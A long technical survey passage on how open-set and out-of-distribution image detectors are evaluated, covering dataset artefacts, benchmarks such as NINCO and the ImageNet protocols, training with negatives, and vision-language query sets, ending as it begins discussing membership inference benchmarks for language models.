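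The low score on cropped LSUN does not show that the dataset is free of such cues. Most of its patches have a uniform colour and texture, and Ahmed and Courville scored about 87.5 on it by measuring only how much edge each picture contains.

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, traced the problem in the resized sets to a faulty shrinking procedure that had left artificial noise in the pictures. To show how visible the noise was, they added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

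TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

and scored each picture by how far this total lay from the training average. This "smoothness score" had an AUROC of 0.957 on resized LSUN and 0.905 on resized TinyImageNet. The researchers then built replacements with a correct resizing operation, and on these the score fell to 0.441 and 0.528, near chance.

Real detectors also scored lower on the new sets. A detector trained to predict how far a picture has been rotated fell from 0.892 on the old LSUN set to 0.777 on the new one, and the researchers' own method fell from 0.975 to 0.903. The new sets also contain different photographs, so the corrected resizing may not account for the whole drop.

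In *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022) removed this doubt by shrinking the same 10,000 LSUN photographs in four ways. The nearest-neighbour method copies one original pixel for each new pixel and discards the rest, which leaves jagged edges. The other three methods blend neighbouring pixels. The table gives the percentage of LSUN photographs that each detector wrongly accepted when it accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 targets.

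| Detector | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest probability | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| Energy (combines all the raw outputs) | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| Gram matrices (compares internal features) | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| AMP (the researchers' own) | 7.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

On the same scenes, the Gram-matrix detector was the best of the four with nearest-neighbour resizing and the worst with bicubic resizing. A developer who chose the best detector from the nearest-neighbour results would have chosen one that mostly detects jagged edges. The other detectors' scores changed much less, so a cue in the test distorts the comparison between detectors as well as inflating their scores.

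### Leaving out categories from one collection

Ahmed and Courville recommend taking the known and unknown categories from the same dataset, leaving each category out of training in turn. CIFAR-10 then gives ten tests in which a detector cannot rely on differences in camera, resizing or file format. Results vary greatly with the category left out. When the detector used the classifier's highest probability, average precision was 49.1 with deer left out and 14.1 with cars left out, although the classifiers recognised the remaining nine categories with about 96% accuracy in both cases.

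They also built harder tests from ImageNet, each with several kinds of dog, car, snake, spider or fungus. The same method averaged 21.2 on the spider test, where chance was 16.7. Tests like these suit a wildlife app, which should ask an expert about an unfamiliar spider but may never receive a photo of a house number.

Surface cues can remain even when all the images come from a single collection. Ahmed and Courville noticed that ImageNet's ringneck snakes, which are small, usually appear in somebody's hand and that its race cars usually appear on a track. If the ringneck is the unknown category, a detector can identify it by the fingers in the image. They rotate the categories because a fixed split may happen to reward one such cue, and averaging over many splits dilutes its effect. Rotation does not remove the cue, though, so the individual results are also worth reading.

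### Grading the unknowns by similarity

The Semantic Shift Benchmark controls how much the unknown categories resemble the targets. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) introduced it because older tests left unclear what counted as a new category. One of those tests used airplanes, cars, ships and trucks as targets and took its unknowns from categories such as bees, porcupines and babies. A detector might succeed on that test by recognising new kinds of object, or just by reacting to a different sort of picture.

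For birds, cars and aircraft, the benchmark uses collections whose categories are all varieties of the same thing. The bird collection has labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues computed how often each attribute occurs in each species and chose 100 species as targets. They sorted the other 100 into easy, medium and hard unknowns by how closely their attributes match those of a target.

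ImageNet has no such labels, so the researchers used its category tree. The targets are the usual 1,000 categories. For every other category, they counted the steps through the tree to each target and added up the 1,000 distances. They took 1,000 categories with large totals as the easy unknowns and 1,000 with small totals as the hard ones. The total is a crude guide to near-misses, since a category that closely resembles one target and none of the others may still count as easy.

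They tested a classifier that uses its highest logit, its highest raw output before conversion to probabilities, to separate targets from unknowns:

| Collection | AUROC, easy unknowns | AUROC, hard unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| Aircraft | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet | 0.787 | 0.728 |

The number of unknown categories affected performance much less than their similarity to the known categories. When Vaze and colleagues drew ImageNet unknowns at random and increased them from 1,000 categories to 10,000, performance fell by only about 0.6 percentage points. This increase raises openness from 0.18 to 0.59 by Geng and colleagues' formula. Performance fell by five or six points when hard unknowns replaced easy ones, with openness unchanged.

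An unknown category must also be new to the whole system, including any pretrained network it uses. Developers often start from a network trained on ImageNet, which contains some of the birds, cars and aircraft that the benchmark treats as unknown. Vaze and colleagues therefore started from a network trained without labels on pictures of places.

### Unknowns that turn out to show a target

If the unknowns come from the same collection as the targets, the categories may overlap, and a photograph labelled as one thing may also show another. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random pictures from each of the commonly used sets of unknowns for ImageNet. They counted a picture as unknown only if it showed no object from any of the 1,000 target categories, even in the background.

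| Unknown set | Pictures that show a target |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is visible in the category names, such as "rainbow lorikeet" among the unknowns and "lorikeet" among the targets. In other cases, an image of an unknown category also happens to show a target, as when a picture of a table knife includes a plate.

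An open-set test can penalise a classifier for being right when a picture of an unknown category also contains an object from a target category. One photograph of a flying fox, a type of bat, has oranges in the background, and "orange" is a target category. A strong network confidently labelled the photograph "orange", which the test recorded as a false positive. A weaker network labelled it "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the test recorded as a correct rejection.

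The effect on the benchmark's easy unknowns is large. If a detector perfectly separated true unknowns from targets, but scored the 53.4% of these pictures that show a target the same as ordinary target pictures, its AUROC would be 0.466 × 1 + 0.534 × 0.5, or about 0.73. The classifier of Vaze and colleagues scored 0.787, so part of its score probably comes from targets that it failed to detect. Whether that is a fault depends on what the classifier is claimed to do. An app that labels the main object in a photograph should arguably reject the flying fox even if the picture also shows oranges.

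Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 pictures in 64 categories. They looked up the definition of every category and checked each picture themselves, with a network's five best guesses shown as reminders of possible targets. They left out any picture they were unsure about. They also cleaned samples of the older sets, which in some cases more than halved a detector's false-positive rate.

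Every NINCO picture has a category, so developers can see which kinds of unknown cause errors. The best combination of network and detector accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, often as sea lions. It also accepted 84% of the doughnuts and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, confusing them with bagels and burritos respectively. Bitterwolf and colleagues advise developers to publish the acceptance rate for every category, not just the average.

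The NINCO paper also recommends testing with very easy negatives, such as plain black, white or grey images, because a camera can produce these when it fails or something covers the lens. One detector that did well on NINCO accepted every one of these images as belonging to a known category. A test with only hard unknowns can therefore miss failures on easy ones that will occur in use.

William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky released ImageNet-OOD in 2023 as another attempt to change the category while keeping other differences between the pictures small. They found that detectors reacted more to changes in appearance than to new categories. ImageNet-1K-OOD is a different set. Bitterwolf and colleagues found a target in 32.1% of the pictures they sampled from it.

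### How far closed-set accuracy predicts rejection

Vaze and colleagues found some evidence that the most accurate classifiers are also the best at rejecting unknowns. If so, developers could choose a model from its closed-set score and worry less about unknown categories. Across several small benchmarks, closed-set accuracy and open-set AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. Across different kinds of network trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 with the hard unknowns and 0.63 with the easy ones. Within the ResNet family, it was almost perfect.

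One proposed explanation is that a better classifier tends to be better calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its chance of being right, so low confidence is a more useful sign that an input is unfamiliar. On TinyImageNet, with 20 target categories and 180 unknown ones, longer training, more varied training pictures and other changes raised the AUROC of an ordinary classifier from 0.577 to 0.827. That was higher than the published scores of methods designed specifically to reject unknowns.

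The link between accuracy and rejecting unknowns is weaker when models use different methods to detect unknowns. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the false-positive rate on NINCO roughly linearly when every network used its highest class probability as the detection score. When each network used the detector that suited it best, the linear relationship disappeared. Pretraining data and method then mattered more, and some of the most accurate networks were surprisingly poor at rejecting unknowns.

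Results in Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, also complicate the picture, although they accept the correlation and cite it as a motivation for their work. They compared ordinary training with supervised contrastive training, which pulls pictures of the same category together inside the network and pushes the others apart. These are some of their results on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, with the highest logit as the detector in every row:

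| Collection and starting point | Training | Accuracy | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, from scratch | ordinary | 78.2% | 0.787 | 0.722 |
| Aircraft, from scratch | contrastive | 66.7% | 0.826 | 0.777 |
| Cars, from scratch | ordinary | 76.5% | 0.793 | 0.712 |
| Cars, from scratch | contrastive | 78.7% | 0.752 | 0.657 |
| Birds, pretrained on ImageNet | ordinary | 85.2% | 0.832 | 0.740 |
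| Birds, pretrained on ImageNet | contrastive | 78.2% | 0.885 | 0.754 |

In all three pairs, the more accurate classifier was worse at rejecting unknowns, but these are the clearest reversals among six such pairs. Across all six, the more accurate classifier had the lower AUROC four times with the easy unknowns and three times with the hard ones. In the bird tests, the network may have seen some of the unknown species during pretraining, a risk that Vaze and colleagues had tried to avoid. The correlation also held in some cases, since the method that Bahavan and colleagues propose usually had both the highest accuracy and the highest AUROC.

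The choice of detector can matter more than any of this. A detector turns a classifier's outputs or internal features into a score without changing its labels. One aircraft classifier labelled 88.9% of the targets correctly whichever detector was used, but its AUROC with the easy unknowns ranged from 0.56 to 0.90.

A closed-set score is thus reasonable evidence about which of two similar networks will reject unknowns better, if both use their own confidence to reject them. It is poor evidence when the training method or the detector differs. It also doesn't indicate how many unknowns a classifier will accept, as CIFAR-10's deer and cars showed. Researchers still disagree about how much specialised methods add when the underlying classifiers are trained equally well.

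### Detectors that learn from a single category

A detector trained only on the target category sees no negatives, so it cannot learn a cue that merely separates the targets from a few of them. However, its test score can still hide the same weaknesses.

Tack and colleagues trained their method on one CIFAR-10 category at a time and tested it on the other nine. The average AUROC was 0.943. The cat detector scored 0.928 with ships as the unknowns but only 0.670 with dogs. Swapping the target and unknown categories also changed the results. The AUROC was 0.950 with cars as the target and trucks as the unknowns but 0.723 with the roles reversed, so testing a pair in one direction gives weak evidence about the other direction.

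A high score with the right unknowns can be misleading as well. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, studied detectors that learn what normal examples look like and flag anything unusual. One of their collections was MVTec, which contains photographs of products and materials, some with defects that people have marked pixel by pixel. The researchers traced each detector's verdict back to the pixels that contributed to it and compared these with the marked defect. They defined

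Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy,

where detection accuracy is the AUROC, and explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the two pixel maps, which is 0 if they do not overlap and 1 if they match.

They compared three kinds of detector. Kernel density estimation scores a picture by its distance from the training pictures. An autoencoder compresses a picture, rebuilds it and measures the error. A deep one-class model measures how far a picture's features, taken here from a pretrained network, lie from those of normal examples. Subtracting the Clever Hans score from the AUROC gives the explanation accuracy in these cases:

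| Detector | Product | AUROC | Explanation accuracy | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | wood | 0.947 | 0.32 | 0.626 |
| Autoencoder | bottle | 0.950 | 0.26 | 0.691 |
| Deep one-class | toothbrush | 0.964 | 0.20 | 0.760 |
| Deep one-class | zipper | 0.924 | 0.18 | 0.749 |

In some images, the detectors responded mainly to features other than the defect. On a piece of wood with small holes, the kernel density detector responded mostly to the grain. One bottle, photographed from above, had a large contamination in the middle, but the autoencoder responded to fine details around the outside. The deep model flagged a damaged zipper mainly because of the boundary between the fabric and the white background.

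Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these errors more to the design of the detectors than to coincidences in the data. They show that with high-dimensional inputs such as images, kernel density estimation roughly measures the distance from the average training picture, so ordinary grain counts as unusual. An autoencoder can rebuild a plain blotch more easily than the intricate but normal edge of a bottle, and its error is then largest at the edge instead of the blotch. This suggests that more normal photographs would not solve the problem.

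The score can justify a closer look but does not prove that a detector uses a shortcut. A detector that responded only to one tenth of a defect, and evenly across that tenth, would be responding to the right place but have a cosine similarity of only about 0.32. A useless detector with an AUROC of 0.5 could also have a Clever Hans score of 0.5. The researchers used some defective examples to adjust the deep model, so it did not learn from one category alone.

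A tester can use the pictures to choose which negatives to add. For the zipper, a tester could photograph damaged zippers with the fabric edge cropped out, and undamaged ones against a different background. If the detector misses the damaged zippers or flags the undamaged ones, its AUROC of 0.924 depended on the fabric edge.

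## Training on some negatives and testing on others

If the lunch app's developers have photographs of burgers, they can train the app to reject burgers instead of only testing on them. The app may then reject nearly every new photograph of a burger, but that doesn't show what it will do with a taco. It could have learned to reject round buns, which would exclude burgers but not tacos. Testing on burger photographs held out of training would not expose this rule, because those photographs show round buns too. The developers would have to keep a whole category out of training and test on that.

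In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) explain that training on some negatives relies on the assumption that a network that confidently rejects those negatives will also reject categories it has never seen. This is true by construction in most academic datasets, but the variety of negatives in real use is almost unlimited. Dhamija and colleagues suspected that training this way leads to the kind of negative set bias that Torralba and Efros had measured.

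### Three ways to divide ImageNet

Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, designed tests that measure both kinds of success separately. Each of their three protocols divides some of ImageNet's 1,000 categories into targets, known negatives and unknowns. Networks can train on the targets and known negatives, and the test has 50 new pictures of every category in all three groups.

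| Protocol | Targets | Known negatives | Unknown categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 kinds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 categories that are not animals |
| P2 | 30 kinds of hunting dog | 31 other kinds of hunting dog | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 animals, plants and objects | 97 from the same groups | 164 from the same groups |

All the images come from ImageNet, so a network can't reject the unknowns by detecting resizing artefacts from another dataset. The Semantic Shift Benchmark uses all 1,000 categories as targets, which leaves none as known negatives.

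Palechor and colleagues measured the distance between categories with WordNet, a tree of word meanings. In P1, the targets are 116 kinds of dog, which are hard to tell apart, and the unknowns are things like vehicles and food, which should be easy to reject. In P2, the unknowns are animals that share features such as fur with the targets. Unknowns are hardest to reject in P3, because they come from the same branches of the tree as the targets. In P1 and P2, the known negatives are closer to the targets than the unknowns are, because earlier experiments had found that very distant negatives don't help in training. WordNet is only a rough guide to appearance, since two categories that are close in meaning may look quite different.

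### What the network should output for a negative

A network with C target categories produces a raw output l for each of them. The softmax function turns these into scores that are positive and add up to 1,

S_c = exp(l_c) / Σ exp(l_k),

where the sum runs over all the outputs. Training then adjusts the network to bring the scores closer to a goal. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, compared three sets of goals on the ImageNet protocols.

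| Method | Outputs | Goal for a picture of target c | Goal for a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | C | 1 for c, 0 for the rest | none, as training includes no negatives |
| Garbage class | C + 1 | 1 for c, 0 for the rest | 1 for the extra output, 0 for the rest |
| Entropic open-set loss | C | 1 for c, 0 for the rest | 1/C for every output |

Dhamija and colleagues introduced the entropic open-set loss. For a picture of target c, it is the usual −log S_c. For a negative, it is

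−(1/C) Σ log S_c,

which is smallest when all the scores are equal. Suppose the lunch app has its three targets and sees a burger in training. If its scores are 0.98 for hot dog and 0.01 each for pizza and salad, the loss is about 3.08. If all three scores are 1/3, the loss is about 1.10, the lowest possible value. The app learns to have no preference among its targets when it sees a burger, and a threshold on the highest score can then reject the photograph.

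A network's last layer computes the outputs from a feature vector, the network's internal description of the input. A garbage class makes the network gather the feature vectors of all negatives in one region, even though a burger and a cat may have nothing in common except that neither is a target. The entropic loss lets a negative share features with a target as long as those features are weak. Dhamija and colleagues proved that, if the last layer has no constant terms, a feature vector of zeros gives equal scores and so the lowest loss for a negative. Training therefore tends to shorten the feature vectors of negatives.

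The two training methods in the 2024 comparison also weighted the negatives differently. In P1, Bisgin and colleagues weighted the garbage class so that its 69,680 training pictures together counted as much as the roughly 1,000 pictures of one kind of dog. With the entropic loss, each negative counted as much as a dog picture, so the negatives had about 70 times as much total weight as they did with the garbage class.

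### Combining correct labels and false alarms

AUROC ignores whether the targets get the right labels. Dhamija and colleagues proposed the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which takes the labels into account as well. For a threshold θ, it plots the correct classification rate (CCR) against the false-positive rate (FPR):

CCR(θ) = target pictures with the right label and a score of at least θ / all target pictures

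FPR(θ) = negatives with a score of at least θ / all negatives

A photograph's score is the highest score that the network gives it for any target category. Suppose the lunch app labels four target photographs. It correctly labels a hot dog with a score of 0.9, a pizza with 0.7 and another hot dog with 0.4, but it calls a salad a pizza with 0.6. It also scores four negatives, giving a burger 0.8, a taco 0.5, sushi 0.3 and a cat 0.2. At a threshold of 0.55, two of the four targets have the right label and a high enough score, so the CCR is 50%. Only the burger among the negatives scores above the threshold, so the FPR is 25%. These two rates give one point on the curve, and lowering the threshold to 0.35 gives another, with a CCR of 75% and an FPR of 50%. The AUROC is 0.75, and it would be the same if the app had labelled the salad correctly with the same score.

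On P1, a network trained with the entropic loss reached a CCR of 40.8% at an FPR of 1%. It correctly labelled 2,364 of the 5,800 dogs and accepted 83 of the 8,300 unknown pictures. Without a threshold it labelled 3,967 dogs correctly, so the threshold that kept the FPR to 1% also rejected about 1,600 correctly labelled dogs.

AUROC can also rank methods differently from a comparison at a low FPR. Bisgin and colleagues applied two scoring methods to this network, the highest raw output and OpenMax, which lowers the score when a picture's features are far from the category's average. On the unknowns, the raw output had the higher AUROC (0.979 against 0.954), but at an FPR of 1%, OpenMax labelled more of the dogs correctly (58.6% against 49.6%). Developers who can tolerate only a few false alarms would do better with OpenMax.

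### How much of the improvement carries over

Bisgin and colleagues tested each network once with new pictures of the known negatives and once with the unknown categories. The table gives the CCR at an FPR of 10%, using the highest softmax score as the detector.

| Training | P1, known negatives | P1, unknown | P2, known negatives | P2, unknown | P3, known negatives | P3, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
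| Plain softmax | 44.1% | 54.9% | 33.9% | 44.0% | 43.3% | 54.0% |
| Garbage class | 61.9% | 54.7% | 46.8% | 39.7% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Entropic loss | 68.4% | 66.7% | 60.6% | 47.6% | 65.6% | 56.8% |

On P3, the entropic loss raised the rate by 22 percentage points for the known negatives and by 3 points for the unknown categories. A developer who tested only with new pictures of the known negatives would have overestimated the benefit about eightfold. On P2, the gains were 27 and 4 points. The garbage class improved results on the known negatives in all three protocols. On the unknown categories, it hardly changed results in P1 and P3 and made them worse in P2.

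The known negatives were harder than the unknowns for the plain networks but easier for the networks trained with the entropic loss. Comparing only the two P3 figures for the entropic loss, 65.6% and 56.8%, would therefore understate the difference.

More of the gain carried over to the unknowns on P1, where the entropic loss added 12 points. A network that has learned to give low scores to foxes and cats apparently gives low scores to buses as well. This worked much less well on P2, although its known negatives were also closer to the targets than its unknowns were. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so the gains of 3 or 4 points could be partly due to chance.

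Known negatives can also help without entering the training data. Palechor and colleagues used them to decide when to stop training, choosing the point at which the network was most confident on targets and least confident on negatives. For the plain network on P1, training stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 120. At an FPR of 1% on the unknowns, its CCR rose from 32.6% to 54.3%, about as high as the entropic loss achieved with the same stopping rule. The gain did not carry over to P2, where the rule lowered the plain network's CCR from 18.9% to 13.4%.

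### When a negative looks like a target

In the 2024 comparison, the entropic loss was almost always better than the garbage class. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, came to the opposite conclusion on the same protocols. They treated training and scoring as two separate stages and tried five methods for each in every combination. One of the training methods was outlier exposure, which is the entropic loss with half the weight on the negatives. One of the scoring methods, GHOST, divides the highest raw output by a measure of how far the picture's features are from what is normal for the category. These are some of their CCRs on unknown categories at an FPR of 10%:

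| Training | Scoring | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | highest softmax score | 71.8% | 50.5% | 64.9% |
| Plain softmax | GHOST | 77.0% | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| Garbage class | highest softmax score | 77.4% | 55.8% | 65.6% |
| Garbage class | GHOST | 78.1% | 64.4% | 68.8% |
| Outlier exposure | highest softmax score | 77.6% | 54.8% | 66.9% |
| Outlier exposure | GHOST | 77.8% | 57.9% | 67.3% |

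The garbage class with GHOST performed best of these combinations in every protocol. On P2, training on negatives with outlier exposure made GHOST perform worse than it did with plain training.

Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute this to what they call magnitude collapse. Outlier exposure shortens the feature vectors of the negatives, and if a negative closely resembles a target, the target's vectors get shorter too. Scoring methods that depend on vector length then confuse targets with negatives. A garbage class avoids this because the network needs long feature vectors to assign high confidence to any output, including the extra one.

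Training a network to reject known negatives can make it reject targets that resemble them. One experiment used handwritten digits as targets and the letters a to m as known negatives, which include i and l, both similar to the digit 1. With plain training, the network accepted and correctly labelled at least 94% of 1s. With outlier exposure, that share was between 66% and 87%, depending on the scoring method, while it stayed above 96% for every digit except 1 and 9. With a garbage class, the share for 1s ranged from 67% to 95%, so that method did not entirely prevent the loss. Some loss is unavoidable when a network has to reject l's that are indistinguishable from 1s.

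The garbage class may also have done better than in the 2024 study because van den Bergh and colleagues trained it with the ordinary loss, without giving the negatives less weight. Other changes in training mattered more. On P3, the plain network using the highest softmax score went from 54.0% in the earlier study to 64.9% in the later one, a much larger gain than either study got from adding negatives.

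Small tests overstated the benefit. One test used four CIFAR-10 categories as targets. Of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a similar collection, 50 served as known negatives and the other 50 as unknowns. Adding a garbage class raised the area under the OSCR curve from 90.4% to 96.3% in this test, but on P3 it changed the area from 78.1% to 77.8%. Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute the difference to the low similarity between targets and negatives in the small test. Differences between the two collections may also have contributed. The known negatives and the unknowns both came from CIFAR-100 and the targets did not, so any such difference would have helped the network separate both groups from the targets.

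### What a classifier may never learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this kind of failure is built into the approach. Their main argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier for telling its own categories apart.
2. It does not reward a feature that is useless for this, even if the feature would reveal a new category.
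3. The usual detectors see only the classifier's features or outputs.
4. They therefore cannot separate a new category from a target if the classifier gives both the same features.

Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of new pictures from these categories correctly, and they then tested it on dogs. Fur or a face is enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the network could classify those pictures without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs. In a plot of the two main directions in feature space, the dogs almost completely overlapped with the cats. The researchers tried to detect the dogs by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's features are from the nearest category average, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies. The AUROC was 0.537, hardly better than chance.

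This result alone doesn't prove that the information was missing, because another detector might have extracted it from the same features. Li and colleagues checked this for networks trained on ImageNet by using an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of both targets and unknowns. A real detector would not have examples of the unknowns to train on. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups when the unknowns were hard. With the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was still below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD.

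They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong because a more flexible oracle might do better. The result also shows that most of the useful information was available. The best ordinary detector scored well below the oracle, so much of the difficulty was finding the right features without knowing what to look for.

Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers selected the directions in feature space that best separated ImageNet's categories from one unknown dataset and computed Mahalanobis distance using only those directions. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made one network worse at detecting two other datasets, one of textures and one of plants and animals. Tuning a detector on one set of negatives may therefore make it worse at detecting others.

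The same thing happened with a garbage class. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the known negatives. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Detectors that use the network's uncertainty have a further problem, because uncertainty can also be high for a picture that isn't new. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several target categories, and uncertainty is higher for these pictures. When Li and colleagues compared only these pictures with unknown ones, the AUROC was around 0.6.

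Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the unknown sets tested, but a network trained this way on CIFAR-10 lost more than 10% of its accuracy on targets whose appearance had changed. With the same training, the lunch app would reject more burgers but also fail to recognise more hot dogs in dim light.

### Familiar features and suppressed ones

The argument shows that such detectors can fail, but it doesn't establish how often they do. In the experiments by van den Bergh and colleagues, a plain network trained from scratch on 116 kinds of dog separated dogs from non-animals with an AUROC of 0.953, or 0.991 with GHOST. Telling a beagle from a basset requires no knowledge of non-animals such as buses, so the network must have rejected them in some other way.

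Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis (2022) offers an explanation. As Sivaprasad and Fritz describe it in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023), detectors respond to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. A bus has no muzzle or fur, so the features the network uses to recognise dogs stay weak. The hypothesis also predicts the failure with cats and dogs, because a dog has most of the features the network uses to recognise a cat. It predicts that a detector will also miss a scratch on an otherwise perfect product, because no familiar features are missing.

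The work of Li and colleagues is thus consistent with the familiarity hypothesis on when detectors fail, but the two have different implications for the successes. If the hypothesis is right, a detector that has never seen a bus can reject one for a systematic reason, and developers can expect it to reject other categories that share little with the targets.

Sivaprasad and Fritz tried to detect novelty directly. They used a type of network that can show which parts of an input account for its internal representation, and treated whatever was left unexplained as a sign of something new. Adding this to a familiarity score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult tests. AUROC improved on the strongest general method by at most 3 percentage points on any of eight datasets, and fell slightly on one.

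Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, reply that networks often do respond to unfamiliar features but then suppress the response. The last layer multiplies each feature F_i by a weight W_i for the category in question and adds up the products:

output for the category = Σ W_i F_i (plus a constant).

Even an unusually strong feature hardly affects the output if it is irrelevant to the category, because its weight is near zero. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this the attenuation hypothesis. Their method, COSTARR, joins the original features and the products W_iF_i into one long vector and compares it with the average vector for the predicted category. It then multiplies the similarity by the highest output, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

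They illustrate the effect with one ImageNet category, using 40 pictures of the target and the 40 unknown pictures that the network most confidently put in that category. The average output was 8.96 for the targets and about 9% lower, 8.14, for the unknowns. The average COSTARR score was 0.647 for the targets and 43% lower, 0.369, for the unknowns. This is only one category, but COSTARR also improved on earlier methods across five networks and several sets of unknowns.

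This weakens the conclusion of Li and colleagues more than their premises. A better detector can recover information that the last layer discards, which fits the gap between ordinary detectors and the oracle, but not a feature that the network never computed. If the airplane-cat-truck network really has no feature that differs between cats and dogs, COSTARR cannot tell them apart.

Some evidence also goes against the simplest version of the familiarity hypothesis, in which unknown inputs always produce weaker features. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that some studies found shorter feature vectors for unknowns than for targets, while PostMax, an earlier scoring method, relies on unknowns having longer ones. They suggest that the pattern varies by category.

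### Choosing from a list of labels

Vision-language models such as CLIP seem to avoid these problems because their captioned training images probably include most everyday objects. Developers can use them as classifiers without further training by writing a list of labels, such as "hot dog", "pizza" and "salad". The model turns the photograph and each label into vectors, then picks the label whose vector is most similar to the photograph's.

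Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, point out that a vision-language model choosing from a list of labels is still a closed-set classifier. Its closed set is that list, or query set, instead of the training categories, so "unknown" means missing from the list. The model may have been trained on thousands of burger images, but if "burger" is not on the list, it picks the most similar label. This failure has a different cause from the one that Li and colleagues describe, because the model may well have the features to recognise a burger, but the developers have given it no label for one.

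To test this, Miller and colleagues ran every picture in ImageNet's validation set twice, once with all 1,000 labels and once without that picture's label. In the second run, every answer counts as an error unless it is rejected for falling below a confidence threshold. The table shows results for three of the six classifiers. The first column after accuracy uses the best of their confidence measures.

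| Model | Accuracy with all labels | Precision when keeping 95% of the right answers | Right answers kept at 95% precision, best measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 46.2% | 3.4% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 56.3% | 5.6% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 58.4% | 11.1% |

Precision here depends on the proportion of answers from each run, but false-positive rates can also be calculated from the counts. CLIP got 31,023 pictures right in the first run. When 95% of those answers are kept, precision is 46.2%, which means that about 34,300 of the 50,000 answers from the second run (69%) are accepted too. For LanguageBind, the false-positive rate is about 53%.

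These rates are probably somewhat too high, because deleting a picture's own label may leave another label on the list that still fits. The researchers acknowledge that their method depends on accurate labels.

Miller and colleagues found that adding more and more labels led to more misclassifications and made the models worse at handling unknowns, even though a list of every object that users might photograph would leave no unknowns. Each new label is another wrong answer that a model could give for a target. Adding "burger" to the lunch app's list would probably help with burgers, but adding "sausage", "bread roll" and "sandwich" might cause the model to mislabel some hot dogs.

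Developers can also add a dedicated negative, a vector meant to attract anything that is not on the list. Most of the seven object detectors in the study, which find and label objects anywhere in a picture, already had one, typically a vector of zeros. The researchers removed the labels of all the annotated objects in each of 4,952 pictures and counted between 100,000 and 1.5 million wrong detections per model, or roughly 20 to 300 per picture. Many of these might have had low confidence, so the counts alone don't show that the detectors were unusable. But with a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections, at best about one detection in five was correct.

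## Testing detectors whose negative class is everything else

A yes-or-no detector has one target category, and every other possible input is a negative. Developers can often collect examples of the target, but for the negatives they tend to use whatever examples are easiest to get. This has caused problems for detectors that check whether a text was in a language model's training data, whether a prompt contains an attack, or whether the model is lying.

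### Telling training texts from later ones

Membership inference means working out whether a model was trained on a given text. Authors might use it to show that a company trained a model on their books, and researchers to check whether a model was trained on their test questions. The target category is the texts in the training data, called members. The methods are known as attacks, and most measure how well the model predicts the text, because models tend to predict text better if they were trained on it.

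Researchers can test a membership inference attack fairly by training a model on a random half of a collection and using the other half as non-members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, explain that this is hard with large models, whose training data is often secret or has no part set aside for testing. Researchers therefore take members from sources the model probably trained on and collect non-members afterwards. The benchmark WikiMIA, for example, takes members from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and non-members from 2023 onwards, so an attack can do well just by recognising how old a text is.

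Das and colleagues tested how well such cues work on their own by building blind baselines, which never use the language model. One extracts the dates in a text and classifies it as a member if they all fall before a cut-off. Another learns from labelled examples which words are typical of members, and a third picks out words or phrases that occur far more often in members than in non-members. The table compares their best baseline with the best published attack on each of eight benchmarks. The percentages are the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 5% for WikiMIA and 1% for the others.

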